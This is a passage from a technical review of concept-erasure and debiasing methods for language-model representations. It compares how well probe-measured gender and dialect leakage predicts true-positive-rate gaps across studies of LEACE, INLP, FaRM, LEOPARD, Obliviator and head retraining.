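Belrose and colleagues measured how much different erasers damage a language model whose own weights stay frozen. In seven models, they removed linear information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer. Erasing it from one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so they fitted the erasers in order, each to vectors produced with the earlier erasers in place. They scored each model by the number of bits it needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better.

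| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only, no model | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the number of removed directions cannot explain the damage. LEACE did less harm than SAL in all seven models. After SAL erasure, LLaMA 7B's predictions were worse than predictions based only on how often each token occurs.

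Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models rely on parts of speech. Fairness experiments with frozen heads have the same problem. When occupation accuracy or the TPR gap changes after erasure, part of the change may come from losing gender information and part from moving the vectors to places where the old weights work badly. A smaller edit reduces the second effect but cannot rule it out. Comparing erasure with the removal of random directions, as Belrose and colleagues did for parts of speech, would help to separate the two effects, but they report no such control for the occupation gaps.

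### Nonlinear erasers and retrained heads

The theorem about equal predictions covers only projections. Two nonlinear erasers can leave the same amount of gender information and still lead to very different accuracy in a retrained head. Simai and colleagues compared their nonlinear eraser with Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator by training classifiers on the erased vectors. On biography vectors from a LLaMA model, when a probe could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy, occupation accuracy was about 81% with their method and between 66% and 74% with Obliviator. Their eraser used no occupation labels. On BERT's vectors, its occupation accuracy was roughly 13 to 18 percentage points higher than Obliviator's at similar levels of erasure.

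These comparisons measure how much occupation information survives, so they do not show which retrained classifier treats women and men more equally. A head with more useful features might depend less on the remaining traces of gender, or it might use them more effectively. Simai and colleagues report fairness results on tweets labelled for sentiment, with dialect as a proxy for race. Their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than its competitors under both demographic parity and the RMS gap.

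## Retraining the head to see whether bias remains in the encoder

Orgad and colleagues changed the biographies that a model trains on, rather than editing its vectors as an eraser does, and then measured gender leakage from the vectors. Nothing in the training pushes the encoder to hide gender, so this is not concept erasure. But they measured leakage and bias in the same models, so their results still bear on whether one predicts the other. They also retrained the head on each encoder, which helps to show whether a smaller gap came from the head or from the vectors.

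### Four versions of the training data

The model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a linear head. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder and head together on one of four versions of the biographies:

- the original biographies
- an oversampled version, which repeats biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation until women and men are equally numerous
- a subsampled version, which reaches the same balance by discarding biographies of the more common gender
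- a scrubbed version, without first names and words such as "she" and "husband"

They trained ten models on each version and measured leakage by compression, which is higher when a probe can learn gender more easily. Then they froze each encoder and trained new heads on the original, unbalanced biographies. The table gives the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women in an occupation, and the sum of the absolute gaps.

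| Encoder's training data | Compression | Correlation, first head | Correlation, retrained head | Summed gap, first head | Summed gap, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

The first row is a control. Retraining a head on the data the encoder had already seen changed little, so the larger changes in other rows are probably not a side effect of retraining itself. Occupation accuracy stayed between 85% and 86% throughout.

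### Superficial debiasing

Subsampling was the best method when judged by the first head alone. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and the summed gap by a third, with no loss of accuracy. But compression hardly changed, and the difference between 3.57 and 4.12 is not statistically significant. When Orgad and colleagues retrained the head, 87% of the drop in the correlation and 71% of the drop in the summed gap disappeared.

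They call this superficial debiasing. The first head was trained on balanced data, so using the gender information in the vectors would have done little to improve its predictions. The retrained head learned from data in which most nurses are women, and the vectors still contained gender information it could use.

The term slightly overstates the result. After retraining, the subsampled encoders' summed gap is 2.16, still significantly below the 2.48 of the encoders trained on the original data. So balanced training did change the encoder a little, though compression did not clearly detect the change.

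In a second experiment, which isolates the head more cleanly, Orgad and colleagues froze a RoBERTa encoder that had not been fine-tuned and trained only a head on each version of the biographies. The encoder had a compression of 10.12, the highest in the occupation experiments. Training the head on subsampled data instead of the original data reduced the correlation from 0.84 to about 0.15, although the latter figure varied a good deal over the five runs. The summed gap fell from 3.09 to 1.62, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Scrubbing the head's training data reduced the correlation only to 0.81.

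All these heads used the same encoder, so a probe would have measured the same leakage for each of them. The least stereotyped classifier in the occupation experiments was built on the encoder that leaked the most. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) likewise freezes a biased encoder and reduces bias on the task by changing only the head.

### Low leakage with most of the bias intact

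Scrubbing had nearly the opposite effect, lowering compression to 1.70 but leaving the correlation at 0.70. Retraining hardly changed either measure of the gap, which Orgad and colleagues take as a sign that the encoder had absorbed the debiasing. But scrubbing had done little debiasing for retraining to undo. The scrubbed and subsampled encoders ended up with almost the same correlation, although gender was far easier to extract from the subsampled ones.

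As in the experiments of De-Arteaga and colleagues, some gender information remained after scrubbing. A probe still identified gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% on the original data. Even among nurses, words such as "midwife" were associated with women, and "emergency" and "forces" with men. The wording of this comparison suggests that the probe was applied to scrubbed biographies. If so, the low compression is partly due to the missing pronouns, and is weaker evidence of how the encoder would represent an ordinary biography.

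Oversampling doubled compression while slightly reducing the first head's gap. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeatedly seeing the same few biographies of, say, male nurses encourages a model to learn correlations with gender. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports a similar divergence for biases unrelated to social groups, such as a model's reliance on negation words to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Debiasing made those biases easier to extract from the vectors.

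Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression predicts how much bias retraining will restore. Their figures support the slightly different claim that compression tracks the level of bias after retraining. The summed gaps of the four retrained groups fall in the same order as their compression scores, but the sizes of their rebounds do not. The subsampled encoders had lower compression than the control but by far the largest rebound, because their first heads had suppressed the most bias.

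Readers should check the paper's main results table against the appendix. For the scrubbed encoders after retraining, the table prints 2.56 for separation and 0.81 for sufficiency, two of the broader fairness measures. The appendix has 0.274 and 5.239, so the printed values are wrong, not just swapped. For the subsampled encoders, the table prints a sufficiency score of 1.32 where the appendix has 8.370. The appendix figures are in line with the neighbouring results. The last error matters because the correct score shows that subsampling lost nearly all of its benefit on this measure too. The score was 1.22 before retraining, and encoders trained on the original data scored 9.70 after it. The conference version by Orgad and colleagues contains the same errors.

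### How much of the bias compression accounts for

Orgad and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the results of individual models, predicting a bias measure from a model's compression. They did the same for coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. R² is the share of the variation in the bias measure that a line accounts for.

| Bias measure | Occupation, first head | Occupation, retrained head | Coreference, first head | Coreference, retrained head |
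|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed TPR gap | 0.049 | 0.449 | 0.817 | 0.752 |
| Correlation of TPR gap with share of women | 0.046 | 0.304 | 0.222 | 0.006 |
| Summed false-positive-rate gap | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 0.773 |
| Independence | 0.251 | 0.382 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| Sufficiency | 0.202 | 0.567 | 0.825 | 0.753 |

The first column applies to someone auditing an occupation classifier as it stands. In that case, compression accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the TPR gap. The more encouraging figure of 45% applies to a developer about to train a new head on unbalanced data.

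The false-positive-rate gap shows the opposite pattern. Subsampled encoders had the smallest gap with their first heads (0.030) and the largest after retraining (0.081). The oversampled encoders, which leaked the most, had the second smallest gap after retraining (0.068). A developer who used compression scores to choose another encoder over a subsampled one would have chosen badly on this measure.

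Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. Retraining again strengthened the link between compression and the TPR gap, though the starting values were lower. R² rose from 0.000 to 0.200 for the summed gap and from 0.023 to 0.120 for the correlation. Even after retraining, compression explained at most a fifth of the variation in either measure.

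In coreference resolution, leakage and bias seem much more closely related. Bias here is the difference in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, between WinoBias sentences that fit an occupational stereotype and those that go against it. Counterfactual augmentation, a debiasing method that adds a copy of each training example with male terms replaced by female ones, reduced this difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points and compression from 1.98 to 1.50. The other method, removing names from the text, had no significant effect on the F1 difference and slightly raised compression. Much of the improvement from augmentation lasted after retraining, when the difference was 6.1 points without debiasing and 3.7 with augmentation.

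There are two reasons to be careful with the high R² values. First, the models trained with augmentation have low compression and low bias, while those trained without it are high on both. A line through two such well-separated clusters fits closely even if compression and bias are unrelated within each cluster. Second, the biographies probe predicted the gender of the person described, while the WinoBias probe predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation word after the pronoun had been masked, which is much closer to the bias that the task measures. A leakage score may predict bias better when the probe targets the stereotype itself.

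### Few conditions and a biased retraining set

The occupation results come from only four kinds of training data. Across the four averages, compression and the summed gap after retraining correlate at about 0.87, but with four points a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The individual models provide more points, but models trained on the same data are not independent tests of whether leakage predicts bias across methods. It would help to know whether, among ten encoders trained the same way, those that leaked less also had smaller gaps after retraining. Compression varied enough to check this, with a standard deviation of 2.4 among the oversampled encoders, but the paper reports no R² within each condition.

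The correlation measure also depends on the reference figures. When Orgad and colleagues replaced the share of women in the training data with the share in US labour statistics, and dropped six occupations that had no match, the measure's relationship with compression disappeared.

The test retrains the head on the original data, which makes bias likely to return. This is realistic for a company that refits its head on whatever biographies it has collected, but not for a developer who balances the data every time. The frozen RoBERTa experiment shows that a head trained on balanced data can largely ignore gender even when the vectors encode it. Whether the debiasing is "superficial" in practice therefore depends on the data used to train the next head.

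High compression alongside a small gap is a reason to suspect that the head is responsible for the small gap, but low leakage does not rule out a rebound. After LEACE, a linear probe does no better than guessing, yet refitting the head undid most of the improvement on the biographies.

Finally, the study covers only one attribute, coded as binary, and its results may not carry over to several biases at once. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested recent debiasing methods on frozen vectors from CLIP, a model that links images and text. On an image benchmark with two co-occurring biases, these methods did worse than an ordinary classifier on the unedited vectors, even when given the correct identity of both biases.

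### Attempts to repeat the subsampling result

Two other groups balanced the biographies by subsampling and found almost no benefit. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with and without balancing and compared the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates in each occupation. The two sets of ratios correlated at 0.94. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran nearly the same experiment with BERT and got the same result.

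This conflicts with the fall from 0.76 to 0.32 used as evidence for superficial debiasing. One possible reason is that both groups had scrubbed the pronouns first, while Orgad and colleagues tested subsampling and scrubbing separately. When "she" is in the text, a model trained on unbalanced data can use it directly, and balancing removes the incentive to do so. Without pronouns, the model has to rely on subtler differences in wording, which balancing may not affect as much. The groups also trained for different numbers of epochs, three against ten. An experiment that crossed subsampling with scrubbing would settle whether scrubbing explains the conflict.

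The evidence on scrubbing is more consistent. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) fine-tuned BERT on the same task, and scrubbing lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.70, much as it had with RoBERTa. Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose vectors lie close to "he" or "she" and removed the top 75. This more thorough scrubbing reduced the bias in every occupation, so ordinary scrubbing may achieve so little because its word list is short.

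Orgad and Belinkov also used the link between leakage and bias to design a training method, which gives less weight to biographies from which an auxiliary classifier can easily predict the person's gender. With BERT, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.60 and the root-mean-square gap from 0.136 to 0.122, while accuracy fell by three points. They did not retrain the heads on unbalanced data afterwards, so the improvement could still be partly superficial.

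### Reusing a debiased encoder for another task

Refitting the head for the same task is a mild test. Companies also take an encoder from one task and fine-tune it for another, and Orgad and colleagues warn that superficial debiasing could then produce unexpected biases. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested this kind of reuse in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a debiasing method, discarded the head, and fine-tuned the encoder with a new head on a second dataset without debiasing. For gender bias, they used adversarial training.

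In the easiest case, both datasets were halves of the biographies. The table gives the average difference between women's and men's true positive rates on the second half, in percentage points.

| Training | TPR difference |
|---|---|
| Second half only, no debiasing | 13.8 |
| Second half only, with debiasing | 9.6 |
| First half, then second half, no debiasing | 12.6 |
| First half with debiasing, then second half without | 12.0 |

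Debiasing the final model lowered the difference by 4.2 points. Debiasing only in the first stage lowered it by 1.8 points, but 1.2 of those points came from training on more biographies. The remaining 0.6 points are about as large as the variation between runs, so little of the benefit clearly survived further training on the same task.

On coreference resolution, the F1 difference on WinoBias was 10.5 points for an encoder first trained on biographies without debiasing, 9.3 for one first trained on them with debiasing, and 8.0 for one not trained on biographies. Debiasing removed part of the bias that the first task had introduced, but skipping that task left less bias.

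Results on other tasks were more favourable. When Jin and colleagues moved an encoder between two datasets of offensive tweets, debiasing in the first stage raised accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 79.0% to 81.2%. When they moved encoders between hate speech datasets, it also reduced false alarms on sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. They did not probe the encoders, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether encoders that leaked less also transferred better.

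Steed and colleagues found less benefit from an edit made before fine-tuning. They subtracted a gender subspace from RoBERTa's word vectors, which weakened the model's associations between pronouns and occupations. After the model was fine-tuned on biographies, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be classified correctly. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction with Jin and colleagues, whose debiasing was itself a round of fine-tuning and could overwrite what the model had learned earlier. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of debiasing a language model before fine-tuning in *How Far Can It Go?* and found that none, used alone, changed task bias consistently. Their probe also recovered gender information that standard bias scores had missed.

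Jin and colleagues froze the debiased encoder in three of their transfers so that later training could not undo the debiasing. Freezing reduced bias in one transfer, increased it in the other two, and made the classifiers less accurate in all three. They suggest that a head on a frozen encoder has less to work with and so relies on simple, misleading cues.

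## Whether leakage and bias fall together across debiasing methods

There is fairly good evidence for using a probe score to tune a single eraser, at least until most of the leakage has gone. A developer doing this removes more gender information and checks whether the gap in true positive rates shrinks. There is little evidence for using the score to choose between methods, on the assumption that the one with less leakage will produce the fairer classifier.

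### Eight methods on tweets and biographies

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested the second use directly. They took fixed vectors for two tasks, predicting occupation from BERT's vectors for the biographies and predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad from the vectors of DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets with emojis. In the tweets, the protected attribute is dialect, African-American or Standard American English, as a proxy for race. They trained a small network on top of the vectors, and a nonlinear probe then tried to recover gender or dialect from the network's last hidden layer. Besides ordinary training, they used seven debiasing methods:

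- INLP, applied to the hidden layer after training
- adversarial training against three probes at once
- FairBatch, which changes how often examples from each group appear in training
- an equal-opportunity objective, which reweights examples to bring the groups' losses closer together
- Gate, which openly adds the person's gender or dialect to the representation and trains with balanced data
- two contrastive methods, which pull together the vectors of examples with the same task label while mixing the protected groups, either overall or within each class

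The table gives the probe's accuracy, the RMS TPR gap in percentage points and the task accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Tweets: probe | Gap | Accuracy | Biographies: probe | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 72.3% | 98.0% | 14.9 | 82.3% |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 73.3% | 97.6% | 11.4 | 82.3% |
| Adversarial | 78.8% | 9.6 | 75.6% | 88.6% | 9.4 | 81.9% |
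| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 75.1% | 98.0% | 10.5 | 82.2% |
| Equal-opportunity objective | 85.7% | 9.9 | 75.2% | 97.2% | 11.6 | 81.7% |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 76.2% | 100% | 9.6 | 83.7% |
| Contrastive, overall | 54.2% | 11.9 | 75.8% | 76.3% | 15.7 | 82.1% |
| Contrastive, within class | 80.1% | 15.9 | 74.1% | 84.9% | 14.8 | 81.8% |

A probe can recover the attribute completely from Gate's vectors, yet Gate's gaps are among the smallest and its accuracy is the highest on both tasks. The contrastive method that mixes the groups overall has the least leakage, but its gap on the biographies is no smaller than with ordinary training. FairBatch hardly changes leakage but removes three quarters of the gap on the tweets.

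INLP also cut the TPR gap on the tweets by more than half, while the probe's score fell by only about one point. One reason is that INLP removes linear traces and the probe was nonlinear. Another may be that Shen and colleagues trained each of INLP's attribute classifiers on examples with the same task label, so INLP removed differences between groups within a class, which the TPR gap measures.

They report that the correlation between low leakage and a small gap was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies, and conclude that the two are not meaningfully related. To calculate these correlations, they sorted the methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs, and drew 20,000 simulated points per family so that every family counted equally. The simulated points add no evidence beyond the 40 actual runs, which come from only eight methods.

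The estimate for the biographies is also fragile. Across the eight averages in the table, the plain correlation is about −0.58, which is further from zero than the published figure, but a correlation across eight points must exceed 0.71 in size to be statistically significant. Without the two contrastive methods, it is about +0.34. These data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. However, Gate alone is enough to refute the rule that the method with less leakage always has the smaller gap.

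The design does not test the other use of the probe. Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best balance between accuracy and the TPR gap, without regard to leakage. Each method therefore appears at only one strength, so the table cannot show what happens to the gap when a given method erases more. Leakage also stayed high. On the biographies, no method brought the probe's accuracy below 76%, compared with about 54% for always guessing "man".

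### Erasing more with one method

Papers that introduce new erasers usually measure leakage and the gap before and after erasure. In the original INLP experiments on the biographies, the two fell together. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) gives nonlinear-probe figures for INLP and for FaRM, the eraser it introduces. FaRM trains a neural network to make the vectors within each gender as uncorrelated as possible, so that a probe can detect no pattern typical of women or men.

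LEOPARD, a later density-matching method from Saillenfest and Lemberger, projects BERT's 768 dimensions onto a smaller number, chosen so that women's and men's vectors have nearly the same distribution. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the erasure stronger. The version in the table first removes the linear signal with LEACE. Obliviator, another later method, reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence between the vectors and the attribute over many small steps. Its developers, Akbari and colleagues, score leakage by the best of ten nonlinear probes.

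Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, do not use attribute labels. Their task is to predict whether an answer on the question site Stack Exchange is helpful. They find the directions in the answers' vectors that vary most closely with the answer writers' self-descriptions, and remove the top 50.

| Eraser and data | Attribute probe | RMS TPR gap | Task accuracy |
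|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, biographies | 99.6% → 94.9% | 0.171 → 0.096 | 80.9% → 77.8% |
| FaRM, biographies | 99.6% → 55.6% | 0.171 → 0.079 | 80.9% → 55.8% |
| LEOPARD, biographies, 350 dimensions | 99.4% → 67.4% | 0.156 → 0.104 | 79.5% → 72.7% |
| LEOPARD, biographies, 250 dimensions | 99.4% → 59.7% | 0.156 → 0.106 | 79.5% → 70.1% |
| LEOPARD, biographies, 50 dimensions | 99.4% → 54.1% | 0.156 → 0.082 | 79.5% → 54.1% |
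| Obliviator, biographies | 99.4% → near 54% | 0.157 → 0.046 | plotted only |
| Obliviator, balanced tweets | over 75% → 55% | 0.136 → 0.091 | 75.4% → 74.5% |
| Profile texts, Stack Exchange | 50 directions removed | 0.080 → 0.038 | 63.7% → 62.0% |

The biography results are for BERT's vectors, and the last row averages over three language models, five attributes and four Stack Exchange sites. The researchers trained a new head on the erased vectors in every row, though Akbari and colleagues only imply this, so none of these results show what an operator with a frozen head would see.

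In every row the gap is smaller after erasure, but not in proportion to the drop in leakage. INLP reduced the gap about four fifths as much as FaRM did, while reducing probe accuracy only about a tenth as much. With LEOPARD, going from 350 dimensions to 250 lowered the probe's accuracy by eight points but did not change the gap. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell more steadily, from 0.84 to 0.27 with 350 dimensions, 0.13 with 250 and 0.01 with 50. Stronger erasure therefore kept reducing the tendency of errors to follow the existing imbalance, even when the typical size of a gap stayed the same.

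Akbari and colleagues run Obliviator on the biographies until the probe is close to the baseline, which in theory should bring the classifier close to demographic parity. But after erasure, women and men still received a given occupation at rates that differed by 0.0147 on average, or 0.41 summed over the twenty-eight occupations. Someone who saw only the predicted occupation, and guessed "woman" whenever the classifier gives that occupation to women at a higher rate, would be right at least 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53.7%. The vectors behind that gap of 0.046 must therefore still contain some gender information.

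### Comparing erasers in the same experiment

Both patterns occur in Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments, which tested FaRM and a related eraser called KRaM under the same conditions as LEOPARD. Differences in probes, heads and data therefore seem unlikely to fully explain why the two sets of results differ.

| Eraser, biographies | Gender probe | RMS TPR gap | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
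| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 0.082 | 54.1% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 0.065 | 51.4% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 0.073 | 55.6% |
| LEOPARD without the LEACE step, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 0.066 | 53.4% |

Of these four strong erasers, the one with the least leakage has the largest gap. On their tweets, too, the method with the least leakage does not have the smallest gap. As LEOPARD kept fewer dimensions (75, 50, then 15), the dialect probe's score fell from 73.3% to 67.6% and 57.2%, and the gap fell from 0.101 to 0.069 and 0.051. FaRM lowered the probe's score to 53.7%, about 14 points below LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, but its gap was 0.071. A developer who chose between these two by probe score would have picked FaRM and gained nothing in fairness.

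The two findings are therefore compatible. Within one method, stronger erasure tends to reduce the gap, but different methods have different gaps at the same level of leakage. Some, such as FairBatch and Gate, reduce the gap by means other than erasure. Pooling the methods hides the trend within each.

### Lost accuracy as a common cause

Leakage and the gap can also fall together because the vectors have lost information about occupation, which partly reveals gender. In the training biographies that Shen and colleagues counted, guessing the more common gender for each person's occupation would be right 62.7% of the time. If vectors identified every occupation correctly, a probe could use them to predict gender at least that accurately. Real classifiers get about a fifth of occupations wrong, so this limit is approximate, but an eraser that pushes the probe's accuracy far below 63% must destroy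 some information about occupation.

LEOPARD's results fit this well. Reducing BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 63.1% and occupation accuracy by about eight points. Going from 300 dimensions to 50 lowered the probe's accuracy by only another nine points but lowered occupation accuracy by almost eighteen.

The gap shrinks for different reasons in these two stages. An eraser that lowered every group's recognition rate by the same proportion would shrink every gap by that proportion without making the classifier any fairer. Between the original vectors and 350 dimensions, the gap fell by 33% and accuracy by 9%, so most of the improvement was probably real. Between 350 dimensions and 50, the gap fell by 21% and accuracy by 26%, so lost accuracy could account for the entire drop in the gap. This is only a rough check, because overall accuracy depends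 mostly on the large occupations, while the RMS gap weights all occupations equally.

A comparison at similar leakage supports this reading, because the smaller gap came with much lower occupation accuracy. LEOPARD with 250 dimensions left the probe at 59.7%, with a gap of 0.106 and an occupation accuracy of 70.1%. The version with 10 dimensions in the last table left the probe at 58.8%, with a gap of 0.066 and an occupation accuracy of 53.4%.

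Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report a more extreme case with vectors from FastText, a simpler text model. After FaRM, the RMS gap was only 0.006, and accuracy was 54.8%. Even a perfectly fair classifier would normally have a larger gap because of sampling error in the small occupations. Unless the figure is a misprint, the classifier probably almost never predicted those occupations.

The Stack Exchange experiments show that lost accuracy cannot explain every result. Shao and colleagues compared SAL, the label-based linear eraser, which removes only a few directions related to the attribute, with a control that removed 50 random directions. Averaged over their attributes and sites, random removal lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and reduced the gap from 8.0 points to 7.5. SAL lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, 0.6 points, but reduced the gap to 4.3.

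The paper's own method, which uses the profile texts, lowered the average gap slightly further, to 3.8 points, but reduced accuracy by nearly two points. SAL guarantees that a linear probe can't detect the attribute in the data used to fit SAL. The profile method has no such guarantee, yet its average gap was smaller. The results varied by attribute, though. For gender on Stack Overflow, the profile method raised the gap from 0.3 points to 1.5.

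The profile method's clearest advantage over SAL was for groups of similar display names, where it had the smaller gap on all four sites. Yet probes trained on the profile texts guessed the right group, out of five, only 22% to 40% of the time, about the same as or worse than always choosing the largest group. The method may have helped by removing other information, such as expertise, that was linked to both the answers and the name groups. Shao and colleagues likewise suggest that profile texts capture a wider range of cues than a label does.

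### Erasers that keep more of the original information

Newer erasers try to lose less information. In MUtE, Saillenfest uses a separate reversible transformation for each gender, so anyone who knows a person's gender can recover the original vector from the erased one. The method repeatedly rotates all the vectors and then reshapes each coordinate, separately for women and men, until both groups have roughly the same bell-shaped distribution. For a new biography, a classifier first predicts the person's gender to choose the transformation, and its mistakes limit how closely the two distributions can match.

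Saillenfest reports that MUtE improves fairness in downstream classifiers. But keeping all the information within each gender does not ensure equal true positive rates, because the head is not given the transformation used for each vector. Suppose that 80% of men and 20% of women belong to a class, and that every member has a higher score than every non-member. A reversible transformation that preserves the order within each gender and gives both genders the same distribution would score each person by their rank within their gender. A head that selects the top half would then select all the women in the class but only 62.5% of the men in it. This gap of 0.375 is the same as in the earlier example with a one-bit representation, even though no information within either gender has been lost.

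In October 2026, Simai and colleagues introduced a nonlinear eraser with a similar aim. It achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on tweets, again with heads trained after erasure. This is more informative than a lower gap alone, because it shows that lost accuracy alone does not explain the smaller gap.

### Skewed training data

The gap depends heavily on how the task and the attribute are related in the training data, and probe accuracy can completely fail to reflect this. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi trained sentiment classifiers on tweets in which 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English, with the opposite proportions among the sad ones. Before any erasure, the probe identified the dialect with 87% to 88% accuracy in all four cases, while the gap rose from 0.15 to 0.24, 0.33 and 0.41. The dialect information was already available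 without the skew, but the skew made it useful for predicting sentiment.

Among the three skewed datasets, those with less leakage after FaRM had larger gaps. With 60% skew, the probe still reached 69.9% and the gap was 0.10, while with 80% skew, the probe fell to 52.1% and the gap was 0.14. The balanced dataset was low on both, at 54.2% and 0.09.

Akbari and colleagues repeated this experiment with Obliviator and measured the gap at fixed levels of leakage.

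| Happy tweets in African-American English | Gap before | Gap, probe at 65% | Gap, probe at 55% | Accuracy before | Accuracy, probe at 65% | Accuracy, probe at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.092 | 0.091 | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 0.241 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 0.321 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 0.382 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

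Erasure brings all four gaps to about the same level, so it removes nearly all of the extra bias that the skew caused. It lowers task accuracy by less than one point with balanced data, but by almost fifteen points with 80% skew. In three of the four cases, including the one with 80% skew, lowering probe accuracy from 65% to 55% did not reduce the gap further. With 80% skew, that last step also lowered task accuracy by six points.

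The gaps level off because leakage is related to only part of the TPR gap. In a test set with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in each dialect, the classifier's gap for happy tweets and its gap for sad tweets determine two other differences between the dialects. Half the difference between the two gaps is the difference in how often the classifier predicts "happy", and half their sum is the difference in its accuracy. Therefore,

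(RMS gap)² = (difference in prediction rates)² + (difference in accuracy)²

The probe limits only the first term. If the test tweets are balanced, as in the version Shen and colleagues used, the second term can be calculated from the published figures. For Obliviator with balanced training data, erasure reduced the difference in prediction rates from 0.108 to 0.024 and the gap from 0.136 to 0.091, which implies that the difference in accuracy went from 0.083 to 0.088. The classifier largely stopped labelling one dialect happy more often than the other, but it remained less accurate on one of them. With 80% skew, the difference in accuracy was still about 0.06 after erasure.

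The same calculation helps explain the result for the contrastive method that mixed the groups overall. Its probe accuracy on balanced tweets was 54.2%, so if no better probe exists, the prediction rates for the two dialects can differ by at most about 8.4 points. Its RMS gap was 11.9 points, so its accuracy on the two dialects must also have differed by at least 8.4 points. Even complete erasure would not close an accuracy gap like this, which could arise, for example, if DeepMoji's vectors carried less information about sentiment in one dialect.

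Methods that train on the task labels reduced the effect of the skew without losing accuracy. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, 80% of the happy training tweets were also in African-American English, and ordinary training gave similar results, with a gap of 0.388 and an accuracy of 72.3%. Gate, FairBatch, adversarial training and the equal-opportunity objective reduced the gap to about 0.10 and raised accuracy to between 75% and 76%. FaRM reached a gap of 0.14 with an accuracy of 63.5%. The comparison is not entirely fair to FaRM, which edited the vectors without using information about the task, but a developer who has that information has little reason to accept the lower accuracy. Three of the four methods with better results left probe accuracy at 85% or higher.

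### An objection to the TPR gap

Saillenfest and Lemberger, who developed one of these erasers, warn that the TPR gap may mislead when task and attribute are strongly correlated, because strong debiasing then inevitably makes the classifier worse at its task. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, who developed another, raised the same objection in 2022. Both papers therefore also report demographic parity.

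The objection is sound, since a gap that shrinks along with accuracy is poor evidence of fairness. But demographic parity has the same weakness, because a classifier that gave everyone the same occupation would satisfy it perfectly. Demographic parity also penalises correct predictions. By Shen and colleagues' counts, a classifier that made no mistakes on the training biographies would score about 0.45, summed over occupations. Saillenfest and Lemberger's unedited classifier scored 0.57, so it exaggerated the real differences. LEOPARD reduced this to 0.43 with 350 dimensions and 0.29 with 50. The fall to 0.43 could mean that the classifier had stopped exaggerating, but it could only reach 0.29, well below a perfect classifier's score, by making mistakes.

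Published scores for demographic parity also disagree. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report 1.68 for BERT's unedited vectors, about three times the figure Saillenfest and Lemberger report under the same formula. The maximum is 2, so a classifier scoring 1.68 would assign women and men almost entirely different occupations. That is hard to believe when the true occupations score only 0.45.

Comparing gaps between classifiers of similar accuracy answers the objection better. On the biographies, LEOPARD with 350 dimensions had a gap of 0.104 at 72.7% accuracy, while INLP had a gap of 0.096 at 77.8%. Their starting points differed slightly. Still, INLP did at least as well on both measures, even though a nonlinear probe could identify gender from INLP's vectors 95% of the time, compared with 67% for LEOPARD.

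## Why internal and task-level bias measures often disagree

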